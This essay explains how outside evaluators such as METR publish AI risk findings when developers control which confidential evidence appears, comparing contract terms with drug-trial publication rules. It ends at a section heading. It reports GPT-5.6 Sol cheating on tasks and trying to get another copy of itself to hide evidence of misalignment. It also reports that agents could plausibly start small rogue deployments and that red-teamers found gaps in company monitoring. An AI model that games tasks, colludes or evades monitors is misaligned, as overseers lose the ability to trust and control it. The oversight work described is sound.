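# How outside evaluators publish AI risk findings when companies approve the evidence

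## Why outside evaluators depend on company information

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. Most of what the public knows about the risks of the most capable models comes from the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evaluators exist to check what those companies report. By 2026, some evaluators did this under an arrangement in which the company shows them internal evidence and decides which facts from it may be made public. The evaluator writes the public report, and the company has no right to approve its text. Evaluators accept these terms because much of the evidence about risk exists only inside the company they are evaluating.

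### What evaluators do and who they are

The most familiar part of an outside evaluator's work is testing a model directly. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes methods that include automated question sets, weeks of probing by human experts, and tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision), such as breaking into a practice computer to find a hidden string of text. The institute also runs studies that compare people who have a model's help with people who have only an internet search. For much of this testing, an evaluator needs little besides the model.

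Outside evaluators need more information from a developer to check its own safety argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this kind of check "confirmation" in its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The reviewer asks whether the tests measure what the company says they measure, and whether its conclusions follow. A quiz about pathogens, for instance, might measure the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of general microbiology. One such review is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had seen non-public material, did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion.

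METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Redwood Research, another non-profit, works on similar problems. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Other evaluators cover a single field. The non-profit SecureBio, for example, covers biological risk.

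Commercial firms do this work too. Anthropic has engaged Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI has engaged Goodfire, which has its own software platform for inspecting models' internals. Government institutes have the state's national-security expertise, which private evaluators lack. The AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023, in some cases before release. It warned in its early account that the science was too young for an evaluator to certify any system as safe.

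How far a reader can trust any of these bodies depends partly on who funds it. METR runs on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, with some money from the AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It reported about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies, and METR's *Featured Research* specifically rules out compensation for risk assessments. It also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. That rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed under half of its funding.

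METR does accept free use of developers' models, which is valuable. When attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026, they used roughly $600,000 of credits in three weeks. The developer had granted all of those credits for free. Barnes seems right to count free model access among METR's conflicting incentives.

### What a released model cannot show

Anyone can question a released model and publish its answers, but outside evaluators depend on the developer for non-public evidence, meaning facts, data, model outputs or documents that the developer has not released. If the developer shares this evidence at all, it does so under a confidentiality agreement.

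Outside evaluators depend most clearly on company information when they assess unreleased models. Developers train and use models for months before the public sees them, and some are never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned in 2026 of three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training had ended between July and October. Evaluators would have learned little about these three by testing the models Anthropic was selling at the time.

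A second kind of company information is the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often keep the raw text from users. An outsider can see that a model deleted a file it should have left alone. The reasoning is some of the best evidence of whether the model misread the instruction or meant to get round it, though it need not match whatever actually produced the act. One of the claims that Apollo Research set out to assess at OpenAI in November 2026 is that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. Evaluators can't assess that claim without reading the reasoning.

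Evaluators also depend on companies for information about what happens inside them. Developers use their own models heavily to write code and run experiments, and they run monitoring systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. METR staff spent three weeks examining Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and later did a similar exercise at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities both times. Customers of either company have no way to look for such vulnerabilities.

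Information about training data and methods is the hardest for evaluators to do without. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in her own name, explains why in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to game them. To find out, an evaluator would want to know what the developer trained the model on and when its behaviour changed. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers roughly this evidence: training data, saved copies of models from partway through training, records of training interventions, and conversations with the researchers responsible.

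All four kinds of evidence bear on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which affects how quickly the risks grow. People outside the companies have been trying to estimate this speedup for some time. They can start by plotting the benchmark scores of released models against their dates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that someone with only those scores could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He wrote that this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. METR, which had the unreleased models' scores, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

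That still leaves the cause open. A company might speed up because it spends more on computing power for training, with little help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also had informal polls and interviews in which Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, around 12 times as productive. I would not rely on that last number, because people judge their own productivity badly, but someone outside the company could not have collected even this much evidence.

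METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible readings, and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain despite METR's access.

### Why developers keep the evidence secret

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information from evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easy to accept, because a full description of the filters that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon would also show people how to get past them.

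Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for keeping secret what is speeding up the company's AI development, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. The second reason could well be right, but outsiders can hardly check it because they would need the withheld details to judge how much a rival could learn from them.

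Security is a separate concern, because confidential information can be stolen from any organisation that holds it. In August, METR (2026) disclosed security incidents of its own. Besides the theft of the access key, attackers spent part of May probing its public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up credentials. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly left unpublished evaluation data exposed, in a database that also contained some sensitive model outputs stored there by mistake. An independent researcher found the vulnerability and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had used it, but a developer would reasonably consider these incidents when deciding what to send to an evaluator.

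Finally, developers hold some information that they are not free to share. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk-assessment teams but withheld customer data and legally privileged information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It also withheld model architecture, which is an ordinary trade secret.

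A fact can be both a legitimate secret and important evidence of risk. An unnamed person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this was a key sticking point and a cause of disputes. In METR's filing system, the most sensitive category of company data has the same overlap. It includes internal incidents, which may be exactly what a safety report should cover, along with architectures, training processes and release dates. Release dates are of great interest to competitors but usually reveal little about danger.

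### How a confidentiality agreement works in practice

Under a confidentiality agreement, the developer shares material or gives access to its systems, and the evaluator promises to use what it learns only for the agreed purpose, to protect it, and not to disclose any of it without permission. These contracts usually exempt information that is already public or that the evaluator obtained independently. The promise normally covers the facts as well as the documents, so an evaluator cannot avoid it by paraphrasing.

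The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle privileged material before they receive any, and then to receive "only the minimum information necessary" for the task. Requiring assessors to show this first is sensible, but the limit on information is hard to apply because evaluators often cannot tell which document matters until they have read several that do not.

Keeping the promise of confidentiality affects much of an evaluator's daily work. In February 2026 METR described a policy that sorts information about access to non-public models, relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation may know what an unreleased model can do, when the tests will happen or which developer built it. They refer to the model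 by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and, by default, to its developer as the playful-panda lab, even when both people in the conversation know which company it is. Only these researchers can generate or read the model's outputs, and they work on a secret copy of METR's analysis code.

The policy also warns staff about less obvious leaks. Meeting-room displays can reveal the names of calendar events, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Truthfully denying that METR has access to one model also narrows down which models it does have. New employees practise for this with mock questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

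METR's staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. For example, they may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a particular component. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has anything close to some capability. Their silence about a developer is no evidence that all is well there, because they might know something alarming and not be allowed to mention it.

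### The company under assessment holds the evidence

A developer controls the material an evaluator uses to judge it, and it has usually chosen the evaluator too. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, experts told Reuters they worried that developers choosing their own evaluators could affect independence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessment teams.

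Evaluators' access in the autumn of 2026 depended on invitations and pledges. Anthropic cited its own earlier commitment and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. When OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no one was forcing it to do anything. The Trump administration had encouraged developers to police themselves. Whatever future audit laws may require, these engagements gave the public no way to send in an evaluator of its choice, and an evaluator that a developer turned away had no contract to enforce.

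## Approving a publication, approving evidence and editing the text

When a developer gives an evaluator access, the two sign an agreement that settles who decides what the public will read. This involves three separate powers. Editorial control is the power to decide a report's claims, wording, emphasis and conclusions. Publication approval is the developer's right to approve or refuse the whole publication. Evidence approval is the developer's right to decide which of its non-public facts may appear in the public report.

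A developer with only evidence approval can insist on a redaction, which means removing a non-public fact or making it less specific before publication. It cannot delay the rest of the report or change the evaluator's conclusions, provided the contract treats those conclusions as the evaluator's own. Suppose an evaluator concludes that an unreleased model could probably evade its developer's monitoring. That conclusion is a judgment about risk, but it also contains non-public information about the model. If the contract counts it as the developer's confidential information, the developer can use evidence approval to block its publication.

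### A scale of publication rights

The possible arrangements run from nearly complete company power to nearly none.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| No right to publish | Keep everything private, or permit whatever it likes |
| Approval of the whole text | Refuse the report, or hold it back until the evaluator changes it |
| Approval of non-public facts only | Remove any of its non-public facts, for any reason |
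| Redaction on listed grounds only | Remove a non-public fact for a reason that the agreement lists, such as security |
| Notice without approval | Read the text before publication and comment on it |
| Work on public models without the company | Nothing under an evaluation contract, though its terms of use may still apply |

METR's first evaluations, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, belong in the top row. The team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further, to see what it could be made to do) and never had the final version. METR later asked people not to describe this work as an audit. An account of the work did come out in March 2023, so findings can appear even when the evaluator has no right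 to publish them, but the evaluator has no recourse if the company refuses.

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's practice was still to approve the whole text. The industry had not agreed on an alternative. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said that protocols for sharing assessors' findings still needed development.

The four-company assessment of early 2026 fits two rows of the table. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participants could redact or anonymise their own non-public facts, but they received the text only as a courtesy, a week before publication, and had no right to approve it. A developer can therefore have considerable control over the facts in a report but very little over its wording.

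METR did not have these better terms in its next project with OpenAI, one of the same companies. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. Terms can differ between reports by the same evaluator, so readers should check them for each report.

Redaction on listed grounds is better known in medicine. Most American and Canadian research universities have written policies that let a sponsor delay a paper only briefly, and only to protect its own confidential information or prepare a patent application, according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*.

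For the bottom row, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations that METR carried out in 2025 without company involvement. They covered DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a set of later models from DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. METR could publish what it liked about them, but it had no evidence from inside the companies to publish.

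Even this freedom is limited when evaluators can reach a model only through an account with its developer. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* reviewed seven AI companies' policies and found that researchers acting in good faith often had to choose between waiting for an access programme that didn't reply and risking their accounts by breaking company policy.

### What OpenAI's contracts say

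OpenAI's agreements with evaluators are confidential, but its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts that OpenAI calls illustrative. Some excerpts refer to a "Supplier" and others to a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party", so they seem to come from at least two templates. A given evaluator may therefore not have signed all of them.

The passage on publication lets the evaluator use its work for research, teaching and academic publication on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's express prior written permission, and the evaluator must submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure. The third condition is a plain case of publication approval, and the printed passage lists no grounds for refusal, no deadline for an answer and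 no appeal. In some contracts OpenAI apparently also owns the work, because the passage refers to OpenAI licensing it back to the evaluator.

The same passage defines confidential information to include OpenAI's non-public models, everything they output, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. An evaluator can therefore avoid this part of the definition by waiting for the launch, but only for the version OpenAI launched, because the definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots".

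Evaluators often test versions of a model that the public never gets. For its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR did part of its work on an early checkpoint, a copy saved before the final model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. If METR's contract contained this definition, results from the checkpoint and the railfree version would have stayed confidential after the launch.

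A second excerpt imposes a general duty of confidence. It covers whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research, as well as the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The work product matters most to readers of public reports, because under this wording the evaluator's findings start out as OpenAI's confidential information, whatever they are about. Because the terms are also confidential, an evaluator would need OpenAI's consent to tell readers about the consent requirement.

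The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public or that the evaluator got elsewhere. A third excerpt adds several more:

- The duty ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret.
- The evaluator may include information in a non-commercial research publication if OpenAI approves it in writing, or if it results from the version of the technology that OpenAI has released to everyone. The text specifically excludes results from unreleased versions.
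- The evaluator may use what its staff develop independently, if those staff had no access to the confidential material.
- The evaluator may disclose what a law or a court order requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

Information that OpenAI gave an evaluator about GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 would become free to publish in the summer of 2027, except for trade secrets. By June 2026, METR was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol. After the two-year wait, the information would be useful to historians but would help hardly anyone decide whether to worry about a current model.

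OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy. Few people would object to either purpose, but accuracy is open to interpretation in a report about risk, where most of the important sentences are judgments. For example, a developer can sincerely believe that an evaluator is inaccurate in calling a risk "plausible".

### The GPT-5 evaluation

OpenAI cites METR's report on GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, as one example of work that came out after such a review. For this evaluation, METR had access to the model's reasoning and to OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to establish whether anything about the model could make METR's results misleading.

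METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote in a forum comment that redactions to the public version removed further details and specific language from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He wrote that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

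There is no particular reason to doubt him, but the redactions fell on the new parts of the evaluation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two advances in method. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also used the assurance checklist, which made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Readers could see all of METR's conclusions, but less of the checklist and the reasoning that would have helped other researchers check them.

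In a note on independence attached to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR said it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the review was a check for confidentiality and intellectual property, and that OpenAI was not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It could also publish the parts of its work that depended only on access that had since become public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. It repeated the note, almost word for word, in June 2026.

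METR understands the review to cover confidentiality and intellectual property, but OpenAI's post also lists factual accuracy. The involvement of communications staff is also a little odd if the purpose is to find trade secrets.

In practice, the review worked much like redaction on listed grounds, but OpenAI's legal right was closer to approval of the whole text. That right is the better guide to where the evaluation belongs on the scale, because the public only sees the reports that OpenAI approved. If OpenAI had ever refused one, an evaluator bound by the printed terms might not have been able to mention it.

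The findings that got through approval are some evidence of restraint by OpenAI. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and that OpenAI's own incidents included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. A company using its approval right to protect its image would presumably have objected to those passages first.

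The same report shows that an evaluator's conclusion can depend on what a company chooses to share. METR normally measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It based its judgment that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. That conclusion was good news for OpenAI, which had no motive to block it. If the scores had suggested the opposite and still been confidential, OpenAI would have had a motive to block the conclusion and, by METR's account, the right to do so.

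### Three ways to change the same paragraph

An invented example makes the differences between these powers easier to see. Imagine that an evaluator has tested the system a developer uses to monitor its AI agents, and that the draft report contains this passage:

> The monitoring system missed 9 of the 40 attacks we planted. It did not cover agents working on training code, and staff took a median of three days to review its alerts. We think an agent could plausibly sabotage research without being caught.

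In the first case, the developer strikes out "9 of the 40", which is an ordinary use of evidence approval. The evaluator can write that the system missed some of the attacks and tell readers that it has left out the number. Readers lose some sense of how serious the problem is, since missing one attack in 40 would be much less worrying than missing nine, but the argument still holds. The evaluator keeps editorial control as long as it chooses the replacement words. If the developer insists on "a small number", it goes beyond protecting a fact and tells readers how to judge it.

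In the second case, the developer asks the evaluator to change "plausible" to "unlikely". Neither word reveals a secret, so under evidence approval the developer has no say, and the evaluator can refuse and publish anyway. Under publication approval the evaluator can also refuse, but the developer can then block the whole report. An evaluator that has spent months on the work and wants most of it published may well accept the change. A veto over the whole text therefore gives the developer a good deal of editorial control, even if it writes none of the text itself.

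The developer might have a good reason for its request, such as a second monitoring system that the evaluator never saw. An evaluator that changes its mind after seeing new evidence still has editorial control if it could have kept "plausible" and published anyway.

In the third case, the developer removes the detection figures, the gap in coverage and the review times, but leaves the last sentence unchanged. Its right to approve evidence covers each of these deletions. The evaluator formally keeps editorial control, because its conclusion appears exactly as written and the developer has added nothing.

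But readers now have much less evidence for judging the conclusion. Readers of the original paragraph could question whether a system that misses 9 attacks in 40 makes undetected sabotage plausible. An expert could disagree, or compare the figures with another company's. After the redaction, readers learn only that an evaluator who saw the evidence holds this opinion. If the developer then calls the conclusion unsupported, the evaluator can't disclose the evidence without breaking its agreement.

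Selective deletion can do more damage than complete deletion. The developer could delete the nine misses, the gap and the delay, but leave in a sentence elsewhere about how many attacks the system caught. The published facts would then count against the published conclusion, and a careful evaluator would look alarmist. An evaluator can only emphasise facts it is allowed to print, so a developer that approves the evidence also gains some control over emphasis, which is part of editing the text.

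A milder version of the third case occurred in the METR report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, METR needed to know how far OpenAI's internal models might be ahead of its public releases. It assumed a lead of 60 days. On that assumption, its worst-case projection for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes, and it adopted 20 hours as a conservative upper bound.

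OpenAI then gave METR confidential information about the assumptions. METR reported that this information let it make a more confident determination, and that it considered the 20-hour bound justified. METR's table of assurances from OpenAI summarises the content of the others, but for this one it records only that OpenAI shared confidential information. METR noted that it had not independently verified any of the assurances.

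The missing fact could have mattered. If time horizons double every four months, the faster of the two trends METR considered, a lead of six months instead of two would roughly double the projection to about 27 hours, which exceeds METR's bound. METR evidently saw nothing to suggest the lead was that long. Readers could at least see the 60-day assumption and redo the calculation with another number, which the invented paragraph would not let them do.

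Redactions can hide the most important facts in drug trials as well as in AI evaluations. The Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed* describes a study of the protocols (the advance plans) of industry-sponsored drug trials. Redactions were most widespread in the sections on matters where published trials are known to have had serious problems, including how the trial defined patients' outcomes, how it detected and analysed harmful side effects, and whether the sponsor could see the data as they came in. Peter Gøtzsche, one of the researchers, said the redactions made the documents "rather useless" for judging whether a trial was ethically justified.

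### Review without a veto in drug trials

Medicine has dealt for much longer with companies that pay for research and hold rights over its publication. In one well-known dispute, Boots Pharmaceutical tried to prevent the publication of research from the University of California at San Francisco which showed that the thyroid drug Synthroid was no more effective than generic versions.

The classic study of how common such rights were comes from Denmark. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006), the Danish version of a letter in JAMA, examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 had other constraints on publication. The sponsor could see accumulating data in 16 trials, and in a further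 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason.

The researchers selected trials that had led to published papers, so they could compare what the protocols allowed with what readers learned. None of the papers mentioned the constraints on publication. The sample was small and came from the ethics committees of Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, but the sponsors of 43 of the 44 trials were multinational drug companies, according to the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). The researchers also looked at 44 protocols from 2004 and found ownership or approval terms in 61% of them, up from 50% a decade earlier.

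Gornall (2009) reports in *Industry attack on academics* that a national drug industry body responded to the study by publicly attacking the researchers' integrity and then formally accusing them of scientific misconduct. He also reports that the researchers had used Danish protocols because they could not get access to British ones.

A larger study by a different team found a similar pattern. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those gave the industry partner the right to disapprove a paper or at least review it.

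That "or at least" obscures the distinction that matters most here, between a right to disapprove and a right to review. The researchers started with separate categories for the two but merged them because the protocols were worded so ambiguously. AI contracts could easily have the same problem. If an agreement lets a developer "review" a draft, a reader still needs to know what happens when the developer objects.

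Published papers did not reliably report the terms either. For 25 trials, the authors' statement suggested that they had been free to publish without constraint, but the protocols for 18 of those trials documented a restriction. METR's notes on independence are much better, because they disclose the approval right in the report itself.

Clearer documents make it possible to separate the two powers. In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) obtained documents for 42 Danish trials with industry involvement, mostly approved around the turn of 2013. They had to sign confidentiality agreements to get the documents, so they could not share their detailed data. The sponsor could review publications in 30 of the trials. In 14 trials the investigators did not have to comply with the sponsor's comments, and in 13 they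 did. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 trials.

The investigators named on the paper only had to consider the sponsor's objections in those 14 trials, but had to follow them in those 13. Whatever the contract calls it, the sponsor has editorial control when investigators must comply with its comments.

Some protocols let the sponsor review a manuscript but explicitly rule out a veto. In the Ebola vaccine trial in pregnant women described in *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of a 2-dose Ebola vaccine regimen*, investigators must send the sponsor a manuscript at least 60 days before they submit it. The sponsor can ask for up to 60 more days to file a patent application, but it can't demand changes to the scientific content or suppress information. It still has an advantage in timing, because investigators may publish data from their own sites only after the main results have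 appeared.

Under the protocol for a brain-tumour study, *Feasibility of evaluating abemaciclib neuropharmacokinetics of diffuse midline glioma using intratumoral microdialysis*, the company has 30 days for an "advisory" review and can ask for a delay of up to 30 days to protect confidential data and intellectual property.

Institutions helped to make such terms normal. After a dispute similar to the Synthroid case, the University of Toronto and its affiliated hospitals agreed not to sign contracts that let sponsors suppress or censor results. They allow review before publication and aim to keep any delay within 60 days, with an absolute limit of four months. A rule like this protects individual researchers because they no longer have to negotiate the terms with each sponsor. It also prevents a sponsor from taking its money to a more compliant department in the same institution.

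Professional guidance makes much the same distinction. The Good Publication Practice guideline of 2022, as summarised in Springer Health+'s *How to publish research*, gives authors control of the content and lets the sponsor review drafts for accuracy, regulatory compliance and intellectual property. Under SPIRIT, a standard for what trial protocols should contain, the protocol should state any restriction on the right to publish, so that ethics committees and funders can see it.

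AI evaluators could borrow most of the publication rules used for drug trials: fixed review periods, non-binding comments, and disclosure of the terms before the results are known. But findings are harder to separate from secrets in AI. A drug trial can report how many patients died without revealing how the company makes the drug, while in an AI evaluation the same fact can be both a finding and a secret. A ban on suppressing results would therefore protect an evaluator only if the contract also made clear that such facts count as results.

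## The four-company report of May 2026, step by step

On 19 May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape those companies' control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR describes it as the first cross-industry assessment of its kind. The companies had the right to approve the evidence, but METR did not need their approval to publish the report.

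### Why METR assessed companies

METR settled on the basic design in late 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, METR wanted to judge whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its most advanced systems. It would assess each company periodically "as an entity" and combine the results into a public report on the industry. The idea grew out of METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that summer, in which it asked whether GPT-5 or its near successors posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

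Evaluators had usually examined one model shortly before its release. This timing is awkward for assessing loss of control, because the developer may already be using a stronger model internally. A model that the developer never plans to release may not be reviewed at all.

Much of the risk also depends on what surrounds the model. An agent that can reach a company's training systems is more worrying than the same agent in a sealed test environment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), by a group based mostly at the research organisation GovAI, similarly points out that agents' permissions, tools and supervision change often and are hard for outsiders to reproduce.

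After the first report, METR still favored periodic company assessments. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes them as "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessments of single models at public release. But periodic assessments leave gaps in coverage. The May report described agents as they were in February and March, so it was at least seven weeks out of date when it appeared.

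Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside developers continuously, partly for this reason. They also warn that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to prepare. But a schedule still has an advantage over letting the developer choose when evaluations happen, because the developer may prefer to invite evaluators when it expects good results.

### Agreements and access

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had advised METR on structuring the assessment and negotiating the agreements, but it did not disclose their terms. Neither METR's progress reports nor the law firm's announcement covers how METR invited the companies, whether any declined, or whether all four signed the same contract.

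Both sides had the most freedom at this stage. A company could refuse to take part, and METR could refuse terms it disliked. Readers later saw the names of the four participants, but METR's website also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. Amazon may have taken part in other work, but readers could not distinguish this from a silent exit, in which a developer leaves an assessment and nobody tells the public.

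The companies then gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR chose the tests, which were four of its own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

Charnock and colleagues classify METR's work on these internal models as evaluation through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model from outside. METR could question a model this way but could not search the company for a stronger one, so it presumably had to trust each company to identify its most capable model.

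METR examined Anthropic in more depth than the other three companies, because the May report also drew on METR's three-week embedded assessment of Anthropic's monitoring. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer with access like an employee's.

Readers see METR's results and interpretation, but they can't repeat the tests on the companies' unreleased models. They may be able to run some of the same benchmarks on public models.

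### The questionnaire

METR also wrote a detailed questionnaire, which all four companies answered. It covered their models' capabilities, how they used AI internally and how they monitored it. Charnock and colleagues report that the answers included information missing from the companies' public documents.

METR chose the questions, which is better than asking each company to send whatever it considers relevant, because METR can notice when a company leaves a question blank or answers a narrower one. But the companies controlled the answers, and an evaluator often has no independent way to check them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report in 2025, it had to assume good faith for many of the company's claims, and it thought its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

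For the May report, METR could check some claims against its own tests. One important question was whether the companies could learn what their models were doing by reading the models' reasoning. The companies supplied information about model architecture and said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR also tested the models on four benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. If a model does much worse this way, that is evidence that it needs written reasoning for hard tasks, and readers can accept this evidence without trusting the company. Outsiders can't test what a company intended during training, so METR had only the companies' statements about that.

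METR's summary of the project presents the companies' answers as one kind of evidence, alongside test results and public information. METR also counted some "noteworthy absences of evidence". Doing so is reasonable, but for events inside a company it depends on the company having looked for problems and reported what it found.

### Private reports and the approval of facts

METR next wrote a private report for each company, based on METR's model evaluations and analysis. Participants could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public report. This order of events comes from METR's own announcement thread, which backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces.

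METR decided what went into each private report, which the public never saw. The company could learn from the report, dispute it or act on it. A private report is useful even if the company later refuses to publish any of it, because the company can still fix the problems the report describes.

A frank private report about a developer's models can also create a legal risk for the developer, which might worry that a court could one day demand it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

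This sequence protects the evaluator somewhat. METR gave the companies its written findings before they decided which evidence could be made public. A company could still withhold a fact from the public, but it could no longer stop METR from reaching a view based on that fact, or later claim that it hadn't been told of the problem.

At the approval stage, each company could remove or anonymise only its own facts, so Google, for example, had no say over what METR had learned from Meta.

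METR's progress report does not mention how many facts the companies refused, or what happened when METR and a company disagreed about whether a sentence was evidence or a conclusion. It also does not specify whether METR's own test results on an unreleased model counted as the company's facts. The illustrative contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 would have treated such results as confidential.

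### The public report and its conclusion

METR controlled the text of the public report, which the companies saw only a week before publication. A company that disliked the result could object in public or refuse to take part next time.

The document is over 300 pages long, but its three main parts take up only about 30. They cover means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed).

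METR concluded that AI agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

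### Pooled findings and unnamed companies

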